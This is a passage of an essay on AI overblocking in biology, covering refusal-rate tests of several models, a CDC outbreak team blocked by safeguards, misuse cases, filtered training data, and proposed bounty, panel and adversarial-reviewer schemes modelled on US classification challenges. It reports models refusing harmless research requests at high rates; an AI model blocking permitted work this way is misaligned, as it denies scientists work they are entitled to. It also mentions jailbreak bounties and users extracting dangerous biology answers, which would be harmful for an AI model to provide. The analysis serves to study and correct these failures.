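Grok 4.20's results are similar in both tests, while GPT-5.5 almost never refuses a harmless question in one and refuses most harmless requests in the other. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 91.5% of the harmless requests in Weidener and colleagues' test but fewer than 30% of the dangerous questions in SecureBio's. Protein design may trigger filters that general questions do not, or a model may behave differently depending on the service researchers use to access it. Either way, the percentage from one test can't be treated as a company's overall rate of overblocking.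 None of the tests measures how much a refusal harms the person who asked, a gap that the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges in its own use of SecureBio's questions.

### OpenAI's reluctance to refuse

According to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives worried more about refusing too many biology questions, since people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. The company trains its models to handle sensitive requests, runs extra checks on some of them and closes the accounts of people who appear to be planning harm. In 2025 it applied stronger biology safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

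Answering more questions increased the risk of giving out dangerous information. After an upgrade in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges.

Many of OpenAI's customers have seen little sign of this reluctance. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan complains that the system blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells. OpenAI offers vetted researchers looser restrictions through its Trusted Access programme, but the virologist cannot apply because the university has no institutional account. A doctoral student in the United States, who uses a personal account paid for by the department, reports being unable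 to use the model for half of the work. Such threads attract people with complaints, and nobody has verified these stories. But they are consistent with the tests, in which GPT-5.5 refused 44% of the routine tasks set by Wintermute and colleagues and 58% of the harmless requests set by Weidener and colleagues.

A company can therefore overblock even though its executives dislike refusals. OpenAI's safety staff may feel pressures that its executives do not, which would fit the blame argument. But GPT-5.5 also answered a third of SecureBio's dangerous questions in May and nearly half in July. A reviewer who fears blame accepts more overblocking to get fewer misses. When a system often makes both errors, the more likely cause is trouble telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

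### A blocked outbreak team and five misuse cases

Overblocking rarely has a victim the public would recognize, but CDC staff come close. Digital Trends, again relaying the Journal, reports that when hantavirus broke out, Claude's safeguards got in the way of CDC scientists whose work involved pathogen information. In May 2026, during an outbreak centred on cruise ship passengers, the agency began evacuating 17 Americans from the Canary Islands to a treatment centre in Nebraska. Officials ended the response on 24 June, according to CDC (2026). Fable 5 came out only in June, so the researchers may well have been using an earlier Claude model. Digital Trends does not report any harm to patients.

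Blocking research should be most likely to provoke anger when the researchers are government scientists handling an outbreak. But the critics in Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) blamed the CDC for updating the public late and not sending scientists to investigate. The trouble with Claude appeared as a brief example in coverage mainly about chatbots helping people make weapons.

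Misuse received far more attention. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. Several national news organizations covered it, as did Fox Business in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Five of the report's cases involved biological research that could help someone develop weapons. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, reported that in each case Anthropic suspected the users of having ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, of deliberately hiding their identity and location, or both. McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the examples included possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read the report before its release,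 told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the findings were "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI.

This is not a clean comparison of blame for the two errors, because Anthropic chose to publish the cases and the headlines credited it with stopping the users rather than condemning it for having served them. But credit can also bias a reviewer. Stopping a suspicious scientist brought international coverage, while scientists whom the safeguards wrongly stopped mostly had to publicize their cases on forums and personal websites. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards in response to the misuse, so the cases probably led to new restrictions.

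Some of what looks like fear of blame may be concern about real harm. In The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, David Relman, the microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its developer, warns that a single failure would damage public trust in science and medicine for years. If so, it would hurt vaccination campaigns and research budgets as well as the company's reputation. A reviewer who bore every consequence would count the lost trust as part of the harm of a miss, and so would set a lower threshold.

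### Gaps left by filtered training data

Filtering a model's training data leaves users with no refusal to complain about, so it helps if outsiders can inspect the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published a sample of their filter's terms in 2025, which lets outsiders partly do this. For example, the stricter version of the filter would have removed an ordinary methods article that mentioned both "bioinformatics" and Taq DNA polymerase.

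Fear of blame probably does not explain why O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text. They were researchers testing a method, with no customers or product to answer for. They more likely thought that losing some harmless text would matter little. That may be right for a general model, but they were not the people who would have to ask it about laboratory methods.

Marshall and colleagues have since proposed a much narrower filter. Developers would leave only the highest-risk topics out of the training data, such as instructions for obtaining dangerous live pathogens, and would keep dual-use research in the model for verified scientists. This division matters because a company can loosen a classifier for one trusted user in seconds, but it cannot give that user access to knowledge the model never learned. But Marshall and colleagues tested only refusals and did not train a model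 on the filtered text. Leaving out the most dangerous instructions might achieve little if the model could work them out from the dual-use research.

Refusal tests would not reliably reveal a gap in a filtered model's knowledge. SecureBio's graders treat a vague answer as a refusal, but they do not check whether a substantive answer is correct. A filtered model that guessed wrongly at harmless questions could still get a perfect score for answering them. To measure how much accuracy on ordinary biology a model has lost through filtering, a tester would need to compare filtered and unfiltered versions of it. Usually only the developer can supply both.

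### Blame, catastrophic stakes or an imprecise classifier

The June block could have been broad because the classifier was imprecise, and it could have narrowed in August because the classifier improved, even if nobody's fear of blame changed. Suppose that users send 10,000 biology requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and that allowing a dangerous request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. An unbiased reviewer would then block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the classifier can tell only whether a request is about biology, each request has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so the reviewer blocks all 10,000. A better classifier might separate 8,500 elementary questions, one of which is dangerous (about 0.01%), from 1,500 research questions, of which 19 are dangerous (about 1.3%). The same reviewer would then allow the elementary questions and block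 85% fewer requests.

A reviewer who felt only a twentieth of the harm from overblocking would have a threshold of about 0.005% and would keep blocking everything. The August revision is therefore some evidence against a very strong bias at Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive, because even that reviewer would release the elementary questions if none of them were dangerous.

Several other observations point to imprecision, including the refusal to explain a k-mer and GPT-5.5's high rates of both errors. Precision can also improve without more overblocking. When Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of SecureBio's dangerous questions by 28 points, its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. But Grok 4.20 separated harmless from high-risk requests better than any other model in Weidener and colleagues' test. If xAI could do that in May, imprecision is less of an excuse for Anthropic. However,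 Grok answered about 18% of the riskiest requests, while the Claude models answered none. A company that feared a catastrophe might reasonably prefer Anthropic's results.

The catastrophic-stakes calculation set out earlier best explains why dual-use research stayed blocked after August. Anthropic was already arguing in September 2025 that biological misuse was a priority because it was severe and increasingly plausible, so it did not invent this reason to defend Fable 5's launch. The restrictions are also tighter for more capable models. In SecureBio's test, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of dangerous questions, while Anthropic's largest models refused more than 90%. A reviewer who weighed the actual consequences would also restrict stronger models more, since they could give an attacker more help. That reviewer would have to guess at the odds, because, as Steph Guerra of the research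 institute RAND told The Irish Times, nobody can run a full test of whether AI would enable a person to build a biological weapon.

High stakes do not justify blocking knowledge that an attacker can get elsewhere. Any school textbook can answer a question about giraffes and natural selection, for example. Even blocking dangerous questions may give only brief or partial protection. One freely available model answered 95% of the dangerous questions in SecureBio's test, and SecureBio estimates that the most capable closed models are about four months ahead of those that anyone can download. The stakes therefore support a broad block on what Fable 5 can do and other models cannot, for as long as that difference lasts.

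The stakes also do not easily explain the difference between two earlier Anthropic models. Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of their harmless requests and all of the riskiest ones. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, but Opus 4.6 had left no room for improvement on the riskiest ones, so the test could not detect any safety gain from the extra refusals. Anthropic might reply that it also has to withstand people who disguise their requests, which the test did not try to imitate, and that refusing a wider range of requests catches more of them.

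Unequal blame fits both the public reaction to the two kinds of error and the pattern of which users had restrictions eased. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let all users search for weaknesses in software, although attackers as well as defenders can use the results, but it did not allow the public to do comparable dual-use work in biology. Cybersecurity teams may simply have more influence as customers. A pandemic could also do more harm than a computer break-in, so an unbiased reviewer might treat the two fields just as differently.

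Anthropic's response to overblocking is evidence against the blame argument. The company publicly admitted the problem, measured it and reduced it within about two months. It also lists customers' complaints about safeguards among the problems that Fable 5.1 addresses, so overblocking evidently has consequences for its managers. An imprecise classifier and an early release are enough to explain the block at launch, and high stakes are enough to explain most of the blocking that remains. Blame might still explain the width of the safety margin. Testing that would require Anthropic's internal records of how staff chose the boundary and what happened to them after each kind of error.

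The August narrowing counts against a strict ratchet, because Anthropic's staff removed a large share of the restrictions without a law, a court or new management forcing them to. However, these restrictions were easy to remove. The company had planned from the start to refine the launch block, so nobody had to overrule a colleague who had judged a particular topic dangerous, and no dual-use research came off the list. A harder test will be whether the company ever removes the restrictions it added after the five misuse cases.

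Refusals have both increased and decreased across successive models. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically in Weidener and colleagues' test. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 requests that its predecessor had usually answered, 21 of them harmless, and dropped none of the old refusals. That single step is consistent with a ratchet. But in SecureBio's test, the next model, Opus 4.8, was among a group of Claude models that refused 11–14% of harmless questions, compared with 21.3% for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 then started with a far broader block, which Anthropic narrowed, and Opus 5.5 appears to be stricter again.

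AI biology restrictions that jump with each more capable model and then loosen could still be getting stricter over time, if they settle at a higher level after each release. Comparing models at launch would not reveal this, because every new model may start with a temporary block. A better test would ask each model the same harmless questions several months after its release, once the company had finished its early corrections. SecureBio's public tracker of refusals could supply this data if it keeps retesting older models.

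## Rewards for reporting overblocking

Outside tests can show that a model refuses too many harmless questions, but the testers choose the questions. Scientists who hit a block during real work know how it set that work back, but most have no reason to spend an hour explaining it to the developer. The developer could give them a reason by paying for reports that turn out to be right.

Rewarding people who report overblocking speeds up removals from the list but doesn't slow additions, because the reviewer's incentives stay the same. In the 1,000-topic example, the reviewer feels only 0.5 of the 10 units of harm from overblocking and lists 180 topics too many. If a biologist earns $100 by showing that one of those entries is wrong, the company can delete it. But the reviewer still feels only 0.5 units of the harm and will list the next such topic at the same 0.05% probability of misuse. To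 change that threshold, the company has to make overblocking worse for the reviewer.

Exposing the errors might be enough, as in Leaver's model, but with a confidential list that depends on whether the employer cares about them.

### Small prizes for government officials

Goitein and Shapiro proposed a reward for American officials who come across needlessly classified documents. The president's order on classification already tells officials to challenge such classifications, but many do not know that they can. A challenge goes to someone with the power to classify, who may be the person who classified the document, and colleagues may treat the challenger as a snitch.

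Under the proposal, officials could challenge a decision anonymously, using a number to follow the case and collect any reward. They would receive about $50 if their own agency agreed with them, or $100 if they won on appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The proposal would cap each person's total rewards for the year.

These sums are small for the effort involved. Agencies overturned about 8% of formal challenges in the 2017 financial year. At that rate, an official with an average case could expect to earn about $4 from the agency's prize, and one with a strong case could expect more. The prize might also matter as a sign that the agency wants challenges.

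Goitein and Shapiro proposed that a successful challenge should not lead to sanctions for the official who classified the information, unless the decision looked like a wilful or egregious breach of the rules. They wanted to protect morale in close-knit agencies, and they expected some officials to keep quiet if speaking up would get a colleague into trouble.

This protection weakens the incentive. An official who classifies too much out of caution rather than bad faith could lose fifty challenges without any penalty. Goitein and Shapiro relied on other parts of their plan, chiefly audits, to supply the penalty. An agency that adopted only the prizes would correct more mistakes but give its classifiers little new reason to avoid them.

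The case for the protection is weaker when the challenger is a customer, because a biologist has no friendship with an AI company's reviewers to preserve. But reviewers might fight every report if each one threatened their promotion, and the panel would need their help to understand why an entry was there. Charging the team that owns the list, instead of the individual who wrote the entry, would reduce this problem.

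### What Congress enacted

The U.S. House of Representatives twice voted to reward officials who challenged secrecy markings. The first bill, H.R. 6575, covered challenges that removed improper markings or led to correct ones. In principle, it could have paid officials for finding secrets that had too little protection as well as those that had too much.

The second bill, U.S. Congress' *Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2009* (2009), applied only to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It would have given employees "specific incentives" for challenges that led the department to remove or lower a marking, and penalized those who kept breaking the rules after a warning and retraining. The department would also have studied electronic tags that showed which documents each official had classified.

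The Senate amended the bill, and neither the reward for challengers nor the penalties became law. The *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (U.S. Congress, 2010) provides only that agencies "may consider" an official's "consistent and proper classification of information" when they give cash awards. These awards are optional and go to officials who classify information rather than those who challenge classifications. They could encourage accuracy if managers checked for both overclassification and underclassification, but managers who noticed only the secrets that got out would give the awards to their most cautious staff.

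The act also required inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, to evaluate classification at least twice. *Reducing Over-classification of DHS' National Security Information* (2013), from the DHS Office of Inspector General, drew on interviews with 100 officials who apply existing classification decisions to new documents. Ninety of them said rewards might lead people to file unnecessary challenges for the money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' post *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape*. The post calls this fear speculative and criticizes the inspector general for dropping the idea without suggesting a trial.

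The officials were not neutral, since their own decisions would have been open to challenge. Paying only for successful challenges would also remove much of the temptation to file weak ones. But somebody would still have to read the unsuccessful challenges, so the officials' worry about wasted time is reasonable.

FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticizes the Pentagon inspector general's evaluation for mostly examining procedures, and points out that overclassification has no generally accepted definition. Without one, nobody can decide which challenges should be rewarded.

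### How often officials challenge secrets

Agencies received 721 formal challenges to classification in the 2017 financial year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government. That was one fewer than in 2010. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) reports a 24% drop from 2016, which implies about 950 challenges that year. In the 2017 financial year, officials also made more than 49 million decisions to carry existing secrets into new documents.

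Agencies upheld the classification in 638 of the 721 cases, overturned it wholly or partly in 58, and closed the other 25. At $50 each, prizes for the 58 successful challenges would have cost $2,900, in a year when the government spent $18.39 billion on security classification.

Agencies usually judge challenges to their own secrets, so the 8% success rate doesn't show that the rest of the challenged decisions were right. Goitein and Shapiro report that when members of the public ask an agency to review particular records, it agrees 92% of the time that at least some need not stay classified. These requests succeed more easily because releasing one record out of many counts as a success, and some of the records may have lost their sensitivity with age. The success rate evidently depends on who asks, what they ask about, and how the agency counts success.

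A few offices produced most of the challenges. FAS found that US Pacific Command made 496 of the 633 challenges the Defense Department reported in 2016, the Missile Defense Agency made 126, and the rest of the department made 11. The six largest intelligence agencies together had three in 2017. FAS suspects that a few commands encourage or at least tolerate challenges, while most are unaware of the procedure or discourage its use. If so, managers' attitudes may affect the number of challenges more than a $50 prize does. ISOO nevertheless recommended incentives to challenge, along with better training.

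Later figures are scarcer. Unredacted reports that ISOO left the number of challenges out of its 2018 report. By 2021, according to FAS, Defense Department officials were telling government auditors that they had few or no formal challenges and relied more on informal ones. A government directive quoted in the National Archives' *Classification Challenges* encourages this, recommending informal questions as a way of "holding down the number of formal challenges". An informal question may correct a mistake faster, but it need not leave a record that anyone could use to reward the challenger or penalize the classifier.

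### Bounties for missed hazards

AI developers have paid outsiders to find the opposite error, where safeguards fail to block harmful requests. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method for getting past its safeguards on ten forbidden questions. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards that covered biological weapons.

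In Anthropic's 2024 contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a filter, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter refused too many harmless questions. The contest did not measure this problem, since a filter that blocked everything would have had the same result.

Anthropic invites feedback on wrongly blocked questions. If a developer pays for confirmed reports of overblocking, the offer will achieve little unless blocked scientists hear about it. The obvious place to announce it is the notice of the block. The prize need not approach $25,000, because a wrong refusal is much easier to find than a universal jailbreak.

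A developer could also run a single contest that pays testers for every dangerous answer they extract and a smaller sum for every harmless question they find blocked. The developer could then no longer mistake an overbroad filter for a good one. But testers would look for the wrong refusals that are easiest to find, which may not be the ones that harm research most. Reports from working scientists would be a better guide to the most harmful refusals.

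### A scheme for a secret list

A company could handle reports from scientists without publishing its criteria:

1. The notice of a block includes a case number. The scientist uses it to submit the blocked request, with a few sentences about its purpose.
2. A panel decides whether the block was right. Its members can read the secret criteria but do not work for the team that wrote them, and they do not see the scientist's name.
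3. If the panel finds an error, it identifies the cause. An entry that is too broad is the fault of the list's owner. If the classifier misapplied a sound rule, as it probably did with the question about k-mers, the engineers are responsible.
4. The company pays the scientist for a confirmed error and gives whoever is responsible a deadline to correct it.
5. When the company judges the performance of the list's owner, it counts confirmed overblocking alongside missed hazards.

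The panel should consider whether answering everyone who might send the same request would do more expected harm than blocking them all, because the rule applies to all of them, however harmless this particular scientist is. It can then count a block as overblocking when blocking does more expected harm than answering, though its members will still disagree about the odds of misuse.

Sometimes the panel will find that an entry should be narrowed rather than removed. The American appeals panel reached a similar result in the only classification challenge it received in the 2024 financial year. It upheld a decision by the National Security Agency but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

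Blocked scientists would need an explicit right to a hearing, which the American panel does not grant even to legislators. GAO reports that in 2020 the panel received its first formal challenge from a member of Congress, denied it, and directed the member to an advisory board.

The company's panel would also need enough staff to keep up with reports. In 2024 the American panel decided 14 appeals from people who had asked agencies to declassify records, and closed another 44 without a ruling. It received 34 new appeals and had about 1,200 waiting, a backlog that would take about fifty years to clear at that pace. A scientist in the middle of a project needs an answer within days, so the company would have to group similar reports and rule on them together.

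### The weight of each confirmed error

The reviewer in the example ignores 9.5 of the 10 units of harm from each wrongly listed topic. If scientists reported every such mistake and the panel confirmed it, a charge of 9.5 per mistake would restore the right threshold. If only 5% of mistakes are reported and confirmed, the charge for each confirmed one must be 9.5/0.05, or 190, because the reviewer expects to be charged for only one mistake in twenty.

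| Share of mistakes reported and confirmed | Charge for each confirmed mistake | Charge as a share of the 990 units for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 2% |
| 20% | 47.5 | 5% |
| 5% | 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 950 | 96% |

At a 5% reporting rate, a charge of 10, equal to the harm from one mistake, would hardly help. It would raise the weight the reviewer gives a mistake from 0.5 to 1 and the threshold from 0.05% to about 0.1%, so all 180 unnecessary entries would stay on the list.

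If each confirmed mistake carries a charge of 190, about five count as much against the list's owner as one missed hazard. Managers may think this absurd for five wrongly blocked biology topics, although each represents another 19 that did not lead to a confirmed report. If a reward persuades more scientists to report, and the share of mistakes confirmed rises from 5% to 20%, the company can keep the same threshold with a charge of 47.5, which is easier to accept.

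Another reason to charge the owner of the list rather than the individual reviewer is that the owner's charge is more predictable. With 180 wrongly listed topics, the owner can expect about nine confirmed mistakes and a total charge of 1,710, which is fairly predictable. A reviewer responsible for ten of those topics has a 60% chance of no charge and a 40% chance of a charge of at least 190. Reviewers might see such a charge as bad luck rather than a reason to judge topics differently.

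Some entries block many more people than others. Suppose a typical wrongly listed topic blocks five people, each with a 1% chance of filing a report that the panel confirms, which gives roughly the 5% rate. A topic that blocks fifty people will produce ten times as many confirmed reports on average. If the company charges for every confirmed report instead of once per topic, the expected charge is also ten times as high, which is right if ten times as many people lost a useful answer. To stop one scientist from recruiting friends to file more reports, the company should count only people whom the classifier had blocked before the panel ruled.

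The company can estimate the reporting rate from its own records. The panel could review a random sample of blocked requests and count how many of the harmless ones had led to a confirmed report. If it judged 400 requests harmless and 20 of those had led to a confirmed report, the rate would be 5%. The company should repeat this estimate after introducing a prize, because more people would report and the old charge would then be too high.

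### Secrecy, probing and abandoned research

People who report a block learn something about the boundary from the ruling. A confirmed error reveals little, because anyone could learn the same thing by asking the model again after the correction. A rejection reveals more, because the original block might only have been a classifier's mistake, but a rejection shows an attacker that experts who know the secret rules consider the question dangerous.

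The panel could therefore announce only confirmed errors and leave all other reports unanswered, whether it had rejected them or had not reached them yet. Honest scientists who got no answer could not tell whether anyone had read their reports, so many would not file a second one. With fewer reports, the company would have to charge more for each confirmed error.

Someone could also file reports to probe the list, sending questions that move gradually closer to the boundary and noting which ones earn a prize. Goitein and Shapiro's annual cap would limit earnings but not the number of questions, so the company would have to cap reports too. It could accept reports only from people whose identity it had checked, and announce results in batches every few months. Anthropic, which already charges for some blocked biology requests, could refund the charge only when the panel confirmed an error.

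These limits would most hurt scientists who have no institution to vouch for them, a group that verification programmes already tend to leave out. Slow announcements would also make scientists wait months for a correction, unless the company fixed confirmed errors immediately and delayed only the payment. But an attacker could then learn the result by repeating the question, so the company has to choose between faster corrections and greater secrecy.

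Research that nobody starts is harder to include in the scheme. A student who expects refusals and chooses another subject has no refusal to report. A scientist using a model trained on filtered data also has no case number to submit, because the model gives no notice when information is missing.

A higher charge can make up for some of the missing reports. Suppose that for every harmless request the classifier blocks, another scientist gives up without asking. If 5% of the blocked requests lead to a confirmed report, the reports cover only 2.5% of all the lost answers, and the charge should double to 380. But the company has no record of questions that people never asked. It would have to estimate their number, perhaps by surveying biologists, and the list's owner could reasonably object to being charged for losses that nobody can identify. A field that scientists had already abandoned would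 also produce no reports, so the owner would not be charged for its entries, however high the charge was set.

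## Adversarial reviewers who argue against entries

An adversarial reviewer is someone with access to the secret criteria whose job is to argue against entries. Because the reviewer can read the whole list, they can object to an entry without waiting for a blocked scientist to report it.

### What the role requires

Like the reviewers, this opponent sees the rules, the reasons for them, and a sample of the requests they block. The opponent must argue for removing an entry or narrowing its wording, whatever their private view. The team that owns the list must answer each objection in writing. A panel that neither wrote the entry nor argued against it then decides.

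Suppose a rule blocks all questions about how chemicals break open mammalian cells. The adversarial reviewer points out that laboratories use saponin for this every day and proposes limiting the rule to a short list of toxins. The rule's owner might reply that the general explanation would also help someone working with a toxin. The panel then keeps, narrows or removes the rule and records why.

Because the opponent can see the confidential list, they can contest entries that no blocked user could identify. Their duty to object also makes it harder for colleagues to treat an objection as disloyal. The written answers show later reviewers why an entry is there. An overzealous opponent cannot unblock anything alone, because the panel decides.

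A red team, by contrast, attacks the safeguards to find missed hazards, as David Relman did when he probed a chatbot for its developer. Each success gives the company a reason to restrict more, and a company with only a red team will learn little about overblocking and a lot about missed hazards. A neutral auditor checks a sample of decisions for both kinds of error, but has no duty to make the best case against any entry.

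### Assigned critics and genuine dissenters

From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Psychologists have tested whether an assigned critic improves decisions, with mixed results.

The most favourable evidence is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from half a century of research. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, but case studies inside organizations supported dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Most participants in the experiments were students and most in the case studies were working managers, so the case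 studies may be the better guide for a company. They are a reason to have the reviewer propose narrower wording as well as attack the existing rule.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more sceptical. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) she describes an experiment in which people in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The experimenters had written all the messages participants saw from the others. Every participant favoured a low award. In some groups one member appeared to argue sincerely for a high award. In others that member sent the same messages, but everyone knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. A third set of groups had no dissent.

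Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held. If a panel reacted as the second group did, an assigned opponent would leave its members more attached to the list than before.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps to know what the critic really believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed comments from a fixed script. In three versions the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the accomplice's real opinion, knew that the accomplice disagreed with the script, or knew that the accomplice agreed with it. None of these versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions that participants suggested afterwards,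 but a sincere dissenter using the same script did.

The benefit disappeared once the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play the part, which suggests that hiring a true believer for the role is not enough. However, neither experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. An injury award has no correct figure, and a panel deciding whether to keep an entry needs accurate judgement more than a long list of ideas. The accomplices also could not change their arguments in response to what others wrote, as a scientist arguing about real entries could.

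Later experiments mostly support the view that real disagreement works better than an assigned critic, though some suggest that a critic can still help. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and mixing people who preferred different options reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) describes groups of three that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to keep putting money into a losing option. An assigned critic may therefore help people who already disagree make use of their disagreement.

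*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured how often 135 groups of three correctly chose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only part of the information, and the members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. When all the members began by favouring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose correctly. When they favoured different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 (26%) did. When they disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 (62%) did.

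Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, apparently because it made people talk longer and mention more of what they knew. One dissenter helped about as much as having all three members disagree. But the largest gain came from having someone who was right, so an opponent's knowledge probably matters at least as much as their willingness to object. A working scientist knows which experiments a rule obstructs, and the reviewers may not.

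Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit found in studies of devil's advocates arises because the method structures discussion. If so, having to answer the opponent in writing might help even when nobody finds the opponent convincing. But De Dreu and Weingart warn that disagreement quickly stops helping as it becomes more intense, which is a reason to keep the exchange on paper and about entries instead of the people who wrote them.

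### The record of the American appeals panel

President Clinton created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel in 1995 to review agencies' decisions to keep information secret. Between 1996 and 2019 it ruled on 3,168 documents that people had asked the US government to declassify. It released 998 in full and 1,367 in part, together 75% of the total, and kept the other 803 classified, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

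The panel's members come from the Defense, State and Justice departments, the National Security Council, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the National Archives, not from groups that campaign for openness. The CIA joins when its own information is in dispute. So a company might be able to fill its panel with its own employees, provided they did not write the entries.

The yearly figures vary widely around the average. The panel released information from 77% of the documents it ruled on in the 2018 financial year and 53% in 2019. In 2004 it was only 26%, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY2004 Annual Report*.

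These percentages don't show how many secrets are unnecessary, because the cases are not a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 secrets are needless, and people appeal against 50 of those and 17 of the others. A panel that judged every case perfectly would release 50 of the 67, or about 75%, although only 10% of all the secrets were needless.

LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals, of which three historians had filed 820. Appeals can take more than a decade, which is workable for people who study the distant past but too long for most journalists. Many of the records are decades old, so their release may mean only that secrecy was once justified and no longer is.

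Agencies also release much of the easier material before the panel sees it. Most requests lead an agency to release something, and Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011) reports that 82% of appeals to the agency against a complete refusal also produced more information. This filtering should leave the panel with harder cases and so lower its release rate. The choices of experienced historians raise the rate, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

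The panel then chooses which appeals to hear first, and may favour the oldest, those from first-time applicants, and those that raise a new issue. Not every release overturns a considered refusal, because people can also go to the panel when an agency has not answered within a year, and LLRX reports that agencies rarely answer that quickly.

The panel also lacks a central part of the adversarial role, which is someone who can read the disputed material and has the job of arguing for its release. The historians argue for release without being able to read the material, and the officials who handle each case can read it but are not assigned to argue for release. People who hold a secret can challenge its classification and take the dispute to the panel, but few do. In the 2023 financial year the panel ruled on no such challenges, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report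 for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024).

The panel's work on rules is a closer match. Agencies need its approval for the guides that let them keep information secret for more than 25 years. In the 2019 round, the panel asked what damage releasing each kind of information would do, and whether the description was specific enough. It eventually approved all 23 guides, but narrowed several grounds for secrecy in the process. Defence agencies, for instance, lost much of their power to withhold information on the ground that releasing it would seriously harm relations with another country.

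Rulings on single documents have had less influence. The 2019 guides told officials to take account of what the panel had already released, but LLRX still complained in 2024 that agencies did not treat the panel's rulings as precedents. The panel also publishes no real explanation of its reasoning, so the same dispute can return with the next document. A company's panel should therefore rule on the entry itself as well as the blocked question, and give its reasons to the people who write new entries.

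### What a successful opponent is worth

The reviewer in the 1,000-topic example lists 200 topics, but only 20 of them belong there. Suppose the opponent contests all 200, and the panel removes 144 of the 180 that don't belong and, by mistake, 1 of the 20 that do.

If a miss causes a loss of 990, each correct removal restores research worth 9.95 and allows 4.95 in expected harm from misuse, a net gain of 5. The mistaken removal restores research worth 9.5 but allows 49.5 in expected harm, a net loss of 40. The correct removals gain 720 in total, so the overall gain is 680, about three quarters of the 900 lost to unnecessary entries.

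Removing one justified entry cancels out eight correct removals, so the panel has to tell justified entries from unjustified ones. If it accepted 80% of all objections regardless of merit, it would remove 16 justified entries along with the 144 unjustified ones, and the gain would shrink from 680 to 80.

The result reverses if a miss costs 99,000.

| | A miss costs 990 | A miss costs 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
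| Removing 144 of the disputed 180 topics | Gain of 720 | Loss of 69,847 |
| Removing 1 of the 20 most dangerous topics | Loss of 40 | Loss of 4,941 |
| Total | Gain of 680 | Loss of 74,788 |

With the higher figure, all 200 topics belonged on the list, so every objection the panel accepted was a mistake. The gain turns into a loss well below that figure, once a miss counts for more than about 1,870.

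A few exceptionally dangerous topics can also turn the gain into a loss. Suppose 990 is the right figure for most topics, but the figure for one of the 144 is 99,000 because its misuse could start a pandemic. The gain then falls from 680 to 190. With two such topics, it becomes a loss of 300.

Before it hears any arguments, the panel should therefore sort the entries by how bad a miss could be. If a miss is rated at 990, the opponent has to show that the chance of misuse is below 1%. At 99,000, the chance has to be below about 0.01%, which few arguments about a biology topic could establish. The opponent could still propose narrower wording for entries rated that high, but the panel should expect to reject most requests to remove them.

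### How the role fails

If someone misuses a topic after an opponent has argued it off the list, colleagues may remember who argued for removal. An opponent who expects this has the same reason for caution as the reviewers and will contest only trivial entries. The company can record each removal as the panel's decision and judge the opponent on the quality of their arguments at the time. It should not pay for each removal, because the opponent would then gain as much from removing a dangerous topic as a harmless one.

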